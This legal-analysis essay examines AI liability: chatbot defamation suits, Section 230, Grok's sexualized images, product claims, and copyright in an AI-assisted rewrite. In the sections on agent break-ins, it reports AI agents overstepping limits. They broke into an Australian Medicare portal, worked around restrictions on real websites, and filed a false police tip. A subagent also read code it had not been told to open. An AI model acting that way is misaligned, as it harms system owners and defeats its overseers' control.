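Falsity is usually easy to prove. Language models *hallucinate*, meaning they produce fluent statements with no basis, and court records can quickly disprove an invented conviction. The harder question is whether the sentence counts as a statement of fact. Courts ask how a reasonable reader would take the words in context, which is why novels and obvious jokes are rarely libelous. AI companies warn users that answers may contain mistakes, and they argue that nobody who has seen the warning takes an answer as fact. But they also sell these products as a way to look things up, which weakens their argument.

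A statement counts as published once one person other than its subject has read it. If a man asks a chatbot about himself and it calls him a thief, he has no claim until someone else receives a similar answer. He may never be able to prove that someone did, because the chatbot writes a new answer for each user and any full record of those answers is on the company's servers.

Fault is the hardest element to prove. A private person must show at least carelessness, and a public figure must meet the stricter *Sullivan* test of knowing or reckless falsehood, which lawyers call "actual malice." When the publisher is an organization, the claimant must show that the people responsible for the publication had that state of mind. A newspaper has a reporter and an editor, but no one approves each of a chatbot's answers. (Criminal law has the same difficulty when an AI agent breaks into a computer.)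 Claimants therefore look for a human decision before or after the false statement, such as releasing a model known to invent things or ignoring a complaint about a particular false statement.

Harm can mean lost business, a damaged reputation or distress. Many states presume harm when the statement accuses someone of a serious crime, though the First Amendment limits that presumption when the statement concerns a public matter and the claimant cannot prove actual malice.

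### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the gun news site AmmoLand.com, used ChatGPT while researching a lawsuit against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT told him the complaint accused Mark Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights organization. Walters, a radio host who calls himself the "loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights," had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl did not publish the claim, but Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the case as apparently the first of its kind.

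On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide. She gave several grounds, each of which was enough to defeat Walters's claim.

Her first ground was that the output was not a statement of fact to Riehl, the only person who read it. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains that she asked what a reasonable reader in his position would have concluded. ChatGPT had told him it could not open the link he gave it, and OpenAI had warned its users about inaccurate answers. Riehl also admitted he had not believed the accusation, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025).

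Cason also found no carelessness. Walters had offered no evidence of what a more careful developer would have done, and he did not contradict OpenAI's expert, who described the company's work on reducing errors. She rejected the remaining argument, that releasing any model that hallucinates is careless in itself. She also treated Walters as a public figure and found no actual malice. OpenAI knew that ChatGPT made mistakes in general, but Walters had no evidence that anyone there could have known that this answer would probably be false. Walters conceded that he had lost nothing, and Cason held that he could not recover presumed damages. She also ruled out punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

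*Walters* does not bind other courts, and its facts were very unfavorable to the claimant, since the only person known to have read the false statement was a skeptical journalist who had the real complaint. The court's treatment of fault may matter more. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reads the opinion as implying that a company disproves actual malice merely by taking steps against hallucination. Every large developer takes some such steps, so if other courts adopted that reading, a public figure could almost never win, even against a company that had ignored her complaints for a year.

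### Claimants with readers who believed it

Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has witnesses who say they read the false claim about it. Late in 2024 its sales staff noticed customers canceling contracts. Former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The state had never sued Wolf River. The company blames Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results, and it sued in state court in March 2025. A local contractor is probably a private figure, so it should only have to prove that Google was careless. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether the statements were defamatory.

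James Keene's case against Google has gone further. Keene went into a prison for the FBI to get a suspected serial killer to talk, a story dramatized in the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that in May 2025 an AI Overview stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Google's software had probably given him the other man's record. In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago let part of the case proceed. According to *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a website that follows AI lawsuits, Google had pointed to its warning that AI "may include mistakes," but Durkin found that the parties disputed whether users had seen one.

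Durkin treats Keene as a limited public figure, so Keene must prove actual malice. To do so, he relies on two complaints he says he made to Google in May 2025, and he says Google privately apologized for an unknown error. According to his amended complaint, an Overview stated in June 2026 that he was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. A newspaper that apologized for a false story and then printed it again would struggle to defend itself. Google can answer that it never chose to repeat the statement, because deleting one answer does not stop a model from generating a similar one.

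In April 2025 the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta, whose chatbot had placed him at the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI, so no court ruled on his claims. In October he sued Google in Delaware over 22 AI-generated statements, including that several women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of the 22 are true.

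In July 2026, Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage a Delaware judge asks only whether the claimant could possibly win, and Google had assumed for the sake of argument that AI output can be defamatory. Adams distinguished *Walters* because that ruling came after both sides had gathered evidence. She also noted that Delaware does not require a reader to have believed the statement, as Google said Georgia does. Google's warnings might still defeat the claim, but nothing before her showed which users had seen which warning.

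Starbuck's most unusual evidence is an alleged confession by the chatbot. He alleges that Google's AI admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users and having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that Starbuck could not call its AI a habitual liar and then rely on its confession. With no evidence either way, Adams thought the AI might be able to examine its own design and report on it accurately. She called the theory "sensational," as does Calvert (2026) in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*. At trial Starbuck will need clear and convincing proof, and the confession is unlikely to supply much. A chatbot does not normally have access to usage records or to its developers' motives, so it may have invented the admission, as it did the crimes.

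His letters are better evidence. Google's legal department received two, on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Their contents are not yet in the record, but if they listed the same accusations, Google could not easily claim that nobody there knew. Google also argued that telling its lawyers was not the same as telling the people responsible for the AI, but Adams would not assume that, since running such a system is "certainly a team effort."

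In Germany a claimant can avoid the question of fault by asking only for an order to stop. On May 28, 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for AI Overviews that had linked companies to an alleged fraud scheme. A search still returned a similar answer after the companies sent Google a formal warning, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. The judges reasoned that the Overview was more than a list of links because it combined several sources into an independent answer that none of them contained. They rejected Google's argument that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly, as Connor reported for DW. Each breach of the order can cost Google up to €250,000. The ruling is not final, because Google said it would appeal.

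### Who creates generated text under Section 230

Section 230 would end many of these cases if it applied, but it does not cover content that the service developed even "in part." Almost any website does something to its users' material, so courts have had to decide what counts as development.

The leading interpretation comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com made people looking for shared housing state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and matched them by their answers. The Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped develop those answers and could be liable for housing discrimination. It was not liable for what people wrote in an open comment box. The test is whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. The court gave the example of an editor who removes the word "not" from a message saying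 that someone did not steal a work of art. A chatbot does much the same thing when it reads an accurate complaint and reports an embezzlement that the complaint doesn't mention.

The argument for protecting generated text is that a language model recombines patterns from text other people wrote, the user chooses the subject, and no employee selects the words. Courts have also protected automated summaries. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result ran together the entries for two unrelated court cases, making a man seem to have been involved in one about indecency with a child. The Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google, which had only excerpted somebody else's page automatically.

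But every word of that search result came from the page, whereas no web page seems to have reported the settlement that drove away Wolf River's customers. At oral argument in a 2023 case about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content and falls outside the protection. The two members of Congress who wrote Section 230 have also said it does not cover generative AI. Protecting a company whose model invents a falsehood would also be unfair, because the victim would have nobody to sue, whereas someone defamed by a Facebook user can still sue that user.

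The argument for protection is stronger when the unlawful content came from somebody else, as when a chatbot accurately summarizes a newspaper's libelous article or a user dictates an accusation and asks for it as a limerick. In such cases, a court could protect the company without ruling on hallucinations.

No court appears to have ruled squarely on whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's answer. OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 in *Walters*, and Google did not raise it against Starbuck. Companies may prefer to win on other grounds than risk a precedent that would bind the whole industry. The nearest rulings came on March 24, 2026, when a federal judge in California reached different conclusions on Section 230 in two cases about scam advertisements on Meta's services, according to the law firm Finnegan. The judge let claims go ahead in *Bouck*, where the victims alleged that Meta had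 helped the scammers create the advertisements. How much the company's tools contributed is therefore a matter of evidence in each case.

### Grok

In late December 2025, X added xAI's image editor to its social network. Anyone could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a transparent bikini. Grok's own account then posted the result publicly under her picture, so one corporate group had made, published and hosted the image.

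Two groups estimated the scale by sampling. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X in the 11 days from December 29. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualized and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children, though the estimate for children rests on only about a hundred pictures in the sample. The *New York Times* estimated that Grok produced about 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. Both totals include images of invented people and of people who asked for pictures of themselves, because the samplers saw the pictures but generally not the requests. Even if only a small fraction showed real women who had not consented, that would be many times the 700 images James Strahler posted.

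Defamation law is of little use to these women. Anyone reading the thread could see the request above the picture and tell that the picture was fake, so it stated nothing false. The Take It Down Act did not help much either, because its removal duty had not yet taken effect and it usually does not cover bikini pictures.

Regulators moved quickly at first. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January and restored it after X promised better controls. California's attorney general opened an investigation and on January 16 ordered xAI to stop (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). At least 30 attorneys general, from Utah and Kansas as well as New York, then asked how xAI would remove the images and let users keep Grok from using their pictures (DC Attorney General, *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*).

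X first limited the editor to paying users, and on January 14 it said it had blocked everyone from using the editor to put real people in revealing clothes. That is the most concrete result the regulators obtained in the first weeks, though Virginia alleges that people could still make abusive images after the paywall.

Ofcom and the European Commission opened formal investigations of X in the same month. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Parliament had written the Online Safety Act on the assumption that harmful images online come from other users, so the Act mainly covers services on which users encounter each other's content. Ofcom could therefore investigate X for spreading the images, but said it could not investigate the stand-alone Grok app for making them.

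Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York on January 15. She alleges that Grok altered real photographs of her, including some from her childhood, to make her appear undressed, and that xAI left the images up after she asked for them to be removed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). She argues in her complaint that Section 230 does not apply because whatever Grok generates is xAI's own creation.

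No court has reached that argument in St. Clair's case, because the parties have spent most of the year disputing where to hold it. xAI moved it to federal court and sued her in Texas, claiming that by filing in New York she broke the terms of service she accepted when she opened her X account. The New York judge refused her emergency relief in January and later ordered a transfer to Texas. In July the judge declined to pause the transfer while she asked an appeals court to stop it, according to *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (Mealey's, 2026). Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California refused to pause or transfer a proposed class action by other women. Three Tennessee teenagers have also sued in California, alleging that Grok turned their photographs into child sexual abuse material.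 Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, sees their case as a possible test of Section 230.

xAI, which is also suing Minnesota over its ban on undressing tools, maintains that the user is responsible. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly making child abuse images with Grok, its first lawsuit against a user, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Responsibility need not fall on only one of them. A user who requests such an image can be guilty of a crime while the company is liable for building a tool that grants the request.

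On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI and X. Both states rely on consumer protection statutes, which were written to police dishonest sellers, and allege that the companies misled the public about Grok's safeguards. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each willful violation and Oregon up to $25,000. X's safety team replied that it prohibits the images at issue and that users deliberately got around its protections.

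These claims require a misleading assurance, so the states need not show who authored an image. Section 230 is also a weaker defense because the assurances were the companies' own words. But a company that promised nothing would be harder to hold liable this way, even if its tool was worse. Oregon avoids part of that problem by also claiming that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unconscionable practice.

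### Suing over the design

St. Clair's lawyers took a similar approach. Their claims include defective design and negligence, according to MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026). Product liability law developed around products such as exploding bottles and unsafe cars. It makes manufacturers pay for injuries their defective products cause, and the victim often doesn't have to prove what anyone at the company knew.

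*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the most important ruling on whether this works for a chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play invented or famous people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She argued that the company had released to children an app that presented its characters as real people and lacked adequate age checks and safeguards. This argument did not require her to show that any sentence was false.

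The companies answered that the chatbot's words were speech and that the First Amendment barred the suit. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech, because the companies had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) qualified. She also let the product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

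Conway left the companies free to raise the speech question again with more evidence. They never had to, because Garcia, Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle. *Garcia* therefore remains one trial judge's preliminary ruling. The speech question is also difficult because the First Amendment protects readers as well as writers, so a court could protect a reader's access to generated text without deciding that a machine has rights. A company that wins on this ground may find it awkward to argue in a libel case that its chatbot's output contains no statements.

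A plaintiff who sues over a product's design does not have to find a person who knew that a particular sentence was false. The claim is also more likely to survive a Section 230 defense. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed parents to sue Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged teenagers to drive too fast, because the claim concerned Snap's own product and did not depend on who had posted what.

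The claimant still has to prove that the software is a product, that it had a defect, and that the defect caused the injury. Proving a defect often means showing that a safer design was available. That should be easy with Grok, since xAI restricted the editor within weeks. It is much harder with hallucinations, because nobody knows how to build a language model that never invents anything. In *Walters*, Cason ruled against a claimant who could not say what the developer should have done.

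Causation is hard to prove when a person's own decision comes between the chatbot and the injury. A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

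Product liability also traditionally covers death, physical injury and damaged property, so it suits Garcia better than Wolf River, which lost contracts, or St. Clair, whose main injury is humiliation. Courts have long declined to treat false information as a defect. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were not a product and that its publisher had no duty to check them. But the court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and it suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be a product too. A chatbot that answers a question about mushrooms resembles the book because it provides information, and the chart because people use it as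 a tool.

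## Break-ins by AI agents and the need for a guilty person

Product liability lets an injured person sue a company without showing that anyone meant harm. Breaking into a computer is a crime, though, and a prosecutor usually has to find someone who acted intentionally. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally get past a barrier, and hacking laws elsewhere have similar requirements. Legislators had good reason to require intent, because an intrusion and an innocent visit can look much alike from the server's side, and a thief differs from someone who followed a bad link largely in what they knew.

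In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. It spread much faster than he had expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. Morris said he had never meant to do damage, but the federal appeals court in New York upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991). The statute required intent only for the unauthorized access, and he had designed the program to get into computers without permission. The operator of an AI agent may lack even that intent, because he can ask for something lawful and find out later that the agent broke into a computer to get it.

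### The Medicare data portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. Early on June 19 it tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

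OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The Prime Minister's office heard on September 19, three months after the break-in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 24 and said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026).

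Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), could not say whether anyone had committed an offense, but he named unauthorized access to restricted data as a relevant one. The Parliament of Australia's *Cybercrime Act 2001* (2001) includes that offense alongside more serious ones.

| Offense | What the person must have caused | What the person must have known or intended | Maximum sentence |
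|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to restricted data | Access to data behind an access control | Intended the access and knew it was unauthorized | 2 years |
| Unauthorized modification of data | A change to data, for example on a government computer | Knew the change was unauthorized and was reckless about whether it would impair the data or access to it | 10 years |
| Unauthorized access with intent to commit a serious offense | Unauthorized access to data or modification of it | Knew it was unauthorized and intended to commit or assist a crime punishable by at least 5 years | The maximum for the intended crime |

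Prosecutors could probably prove the physical elements of the two lesser offenses. Under Australian law, a person "causes" unauthorized access if his conduct "substantially contributes to it," which fits a company that built the agent, set its task and let it reach the internet. The agent also created a small test file on the server, and any addition to data counts as a modification.

A conviction would require someone at OpenAI to have known about the access and known that it was unauthorized, but apparently nobody there noticed it for weeks. The agent's own "knowledge" would not count. Hattie points out that an agent has no legal personality, so a prosecutor must prove intention or knowledge in the person or company that deployed it. He expects that to be "very difficult" when the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

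Australia has an unusually broad rule for companies. Under its Criminal Code, a company has the necessary intention or knowledge if it "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offense, and prosecutors can prove this by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated lawbreaking. In the United States, a company is usually guilty only if an employee is. An Australian prosecutor could argue that a company tolerates break-ins if it runs agents without safeguards or monitoring. But prosecutors have rarely relied on the culture rule, and careless supervision of a research project falls short of tolerating crime.

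The programmer mortoray (2026) goes further in *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?*, arguing that the companies did intend these break-ins because they were a foreseeable result of deliberate design choices. Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT University in Melbourne, likewise told Information Age that developers program these models to overcome obstacles. Under the Criminal Code, a person intends a result if she means to bring it about or is aware that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events." Knowingly taking a substantial risk is only recklessness, which is not enough for the access offense.

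OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of billions of agent runs. A company that knows a few runs in billions may end in a break-in has knowingly taken a risk, but it is hard to say that break-ins happen in the ordinary course of events. Mortoray's argument would be stronger against a company that kept running a kind of test that had already led to several break-ins.

### Australia's proposed offense

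On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned after the breach. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government plans a dedicated AI safety regulator that could penalize companies for breaching safety duties, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly." The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offense for companies that develop a model that "engages in harmful conduct" and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

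The idea comes from bribery law. Under Britain's Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Australia adopted a similar rule for foreign bribery in 2024. Prosecutors need not show that the directors knew, but they still have to show that a person paid or offered a bribe. The AI proposal would drop that requirement too, so a company could be guilty when only a model had acted.

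The lawyer Avinash Singh told Taylor (2026, *Humans or robots?*) that no current offense covers harm that AI causes "without human intent or negligence," and that the proposal is meant to fill this gap. Tony Burke, the minister responsible for cybersecurity, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded."

Parliament would have to decide what counts as harmful conduct. Bribery is already a defined crime, but a model's harmful conduct might include a break-in, a libel or bad medical advice. Parliament would also have to decide whether prosecutors must prove that the company's precautions were unreasonable or, as under the Bribery Act, the company must prove that they were adequate. That choice matters a great deal when nearly all the evidence is on the company's servers.

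The offense is still under consideration. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* calls it a world first. A new offense would ordinarily apply only to later conduct, and so not to the June breach. When a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

### Tests that reached real websites

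Anthropic had already disclosed three cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems, according to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes unintended actions its Claude models took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

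When a human intruder works around a restriction, a prosecutor can use that as evidence because it suggests he knew he was not allowed in. When software does it, the workaround is little evidence of what any person knew. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. Laws against false reports to the police generally require the person reporting to know that the report is false, and no person appears to have known about this one when it was sent. The police marked the tip as spam. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable," according to Fortune.

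The European Commission can act against the companies without a hacking charge. The EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against security failures and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks these rules "intentionally or negligently," so carelessness is enough. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) cites a Euronews report that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

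Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply because the break-ins happened during research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before the developer places it on the market. The exemption might well cover OpenAI's Medicare agent, which was internal. But Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale for months when it wrote to the Philadelphia police, and one of the two models behind a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was also public.

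The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions." The Act defines this more narrowly than the phrase suggests, as a planned trial outside a laboratory to gather data on whether a system meets the rules. A company whose agent reached a government website can reply that it planned a laboratory test that went wrong. If that reply succeeds, the companies will have escaped the Act because their containment failed by accident, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a safety law.

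### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

In the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, by contrast, people intended the access. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for customers through their Amazon accounts. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and, in November 2025, sued it in federal court in San Francisco under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California statute. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser and got around a technical block.

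A company can bring a civil claim under the federal act if the unauthorized access cost it at least $5,000 in a year, and staff time spent responding can count toward that amount. The main question is whose authorization matters. The customer is allowed to use her own account and has asked the assistant to do so for her, but Amazon owns the computers and has refused permission.

The Ninth Circuit had faced a similar conflict in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that collected people's social media accounts in one place, and its users gave it permission to enter their Facebook accounts. Facebook ordered Power by letter to stop and blocked its internet addresses, but Power switched addresses and continued. The court held that the users' permission was not enough once Facebook had expressly refused. It compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit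 box, brings a shotgun to the bank and is thrown out. The friend's consent would not entitle him to return.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney followed that reasoning. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, and granted a preliminary injunction against the assistant's use of password-protected accounts. She delayed the injunction for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit then put the injunction on hold.

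That summer the Ninth Circuit treated the assistant as a tool, so the person who enters the account must be the customer, Perplexity or both. If it is the customer, she is entering an account she is allowed to use, and Amazon is objecting to her choice of browser. If it is Perplexity, the company resembles Power after it received Facebook's letter. Much depends on how the software works. Comet runs on the customer's computer, which favors Perplexity, but Perplexity's servers determine the assistant's next step. The appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, so the court could decide only whether to stop the assistant while the lawsuit continued. To win a final judgment, Amazon would have to prove its claim.

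The outcome could matter beyond Comet, because the same words define both the civil claim and a federal crime. If a website's refusal outweighs its customer's consent, a company that keeps sending an assistant to the site after a warning letter risks prosecution as well as a lawsuit. If the customer's consent is enough, a website will have to rely on technical blocks and contract law to keep out assistants that its customers want to use.

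### Liability without intent

Negligence is the most familiar alternative to proving intent. The claimant must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that the failure caused her a kind of loss that the law compensates. Reasonable precautions should be easier to identify for break-ins than for a chatbot's false statements. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that a developer can prevent them by "disconnecting the computer it is running on from the internet." Anthropic's suspension of live access shows that a company can do so, at least for its own evaluations.

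Loss is harder to prove. The agent in Australia damaged little, and Services Australia's main loss was presumably the staff time spent investigating. Many American states don't let someone sue a stranger for negligence over purely financial loss. Australia plans a "Digital Duty of Care," which GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* describes as making AI companies responsible for building in safety. It might fill part of this gap if a regulator could enforce it without proving a victim's loss.

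Another approach would make whoever runs an agent liable for its acts, as an employer is for an employee's. The claimant would have to prove that the company ran the agent and that the act fell within the agent's assigned task, but not that anyone was careless. The blogger outsideshot proposes a similar rule in *Capability is not culpability*, written after another OpenAI incident, and objects that OpenAI has not published the instructions given to the agent in that incident. Without them, outsiders cannot tell what the task included. The Medicare agent had a lawful subject to research but used an unlawful method. Employers are often liable in such cases because the employee is still doing the assigned work, as when a delivery driver speeds while making deliveries.

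Existing agency law does not quite extend an employer's liability to the user of an AI agent. An employer is liable for a wrong that an employee commits, but software cannot commit one. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them," so the claimant has to prove that the user was at fault. Since January 2026, defendants in California civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system have been barred from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove everything else, including negligence if that is her claim.

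Legislators could also make developers liable for failing to report a break-in. Under California's SB 53, a developer of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. The state would have to prove that the law covers the developer, that a reportable incident occurred, and that the developer learned of it and missed the deadline, but not that anyone intended the incident. OpenAI documented the Medicare breach 29 days before it emailed Services Australia, so it would have missed either deadline if the breach had been reportable.

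The break-in probably was not reportable under SB 53. A loss of control over a model counts in California only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk," which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it can cover a break-in with no guilty person. But the threshold is so high that it excludes minor break-ins, which might give early warning of worse ones.

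A report to the California state government also does not notify the owner of the website. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate." It recommended that Australia consider mandatory, time-bound reporting covering "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents," and did not mention death or a billion dollars. But the recommendation creates no duty, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it has no start date.

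## Rewritten code and copied models when the output has no owner

Hacking law protects what a company keeps behind a login, but code published for everyone to read needs other protection, usually copyright. Copyright leaves rivals free to write different code that does the same job. For decades this gap mattered little, because rewriting a program from scratch usually cost far more than obeying its license.

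### Copyleft and the clean room

An open-source license gives anyone the copyright owner's permission to copy, change and share a program. Permissive licenses, such as the MIT license, require little more than keeping a copyright notice. A *copyleft* license also requires people who distribute a modified version to release it under the same terms. The LGPL is a copyleft license for libraries, which are code that other programs use. A company can use an LGPL library inside a closed-source product, but if it distributes a changed version of the library, that version must stay open.

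Copyleft is an incidental hook because it keeps shared code from becoming private by using a law that lets owners forbid copying. Its trigger element is copying or adapting protected code. Someone who does neither needs no permission, so they never have to accept the license's conditions.

Companies have long used a method called a clean room to match a rival's program without copying its code. Compaq used it in 1982 to make its own version of the IBM BIOS, the built-in code that starts a personal computer. One team studied IBM's code and wrote a specification, and a separate team wrote new code from the specification alone. Such a project used to take several teams weeks or months. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* that coding agents can do a version of it in hours.

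### The chardet dispute

Chardet is a Python library that detects a text's character encoding so that Japanese, for example, doesn't turn into gibberish. It gets more than 130 million downloads a month. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 by translating a detector written for Mozilla from C++ into Python, and released it under the LGPL. He left the public internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has maintained chardet since 2012. In 2015 Python's developers considered adding it to the standard library, which comes with every copy of Python, but the LGPL ruled it out. Blanchard wrote in 2021 that he would change the license if he could but saw no way to, as Corbet (2026) recalls in *The relicensing of chardet* for LWN, a Linux news site.

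On March 2, 2026, Blanchard released version 7.0.0, which chardet's *Changelog* (2026) describes as a "ground-up, MIT-licensed rewrite" with the same name and interface. It ran 41 times as fast as the previous version. Blanchard designed it and Anthropic's Claude wrote the code, in five days. Two days after the release, Pilgrim reappeared on GitHub, where the project keeps its code, to say that Blanchard had no right to change the license. He called the claim of a complete rewrite irrelevant, given Blanchard's "ample exposure to the originally licensed code," and said that a "fancy code generator" gave him no extra rights.

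Blanchard conceded that he had not run a true clean room, since he knew the old code better than almost anyone. But he argued that a clean room is only a way to ensure that new code does not derive from old code, and that he could show this by comparing the two. He used JPlag, a plagiarism checker popular with universities, which ignores variable names and formatting. It measured an average similarity of 0.04% between versions 6 and 7, and a maximum of 1.3%. Only three passages matched, and all were routine, such as lists of imported modules. Most earlier releases had matched their predecessors by more than 80%.

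Blanchard had also said that he started with "no access to the old source tree," which was too strong. He later published the transcripts of every session and a list of the times Claude had seen the old code. On the first day, one of Claude's subagents (helpers that it starts for part of a task) tried to open the old code, and he refused permission. He then told Claude to consult three old files that were entirely or mostly his own work. Two days after Claude finished the detection engine, its subagents read a 567-line file from version 6 that he had not told them to open. Version records credit Blanchard with 510 of those lines and Pilgrim with 32.

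The late reading cannot have shaped an engine that already existed. Claude's training is harder to rule out as an influence. When Blanchard asked Claude to describe the old library from memory, it gave a detailed account of the design, though it got several parts wrong.

### What Pilgrim would have to prove

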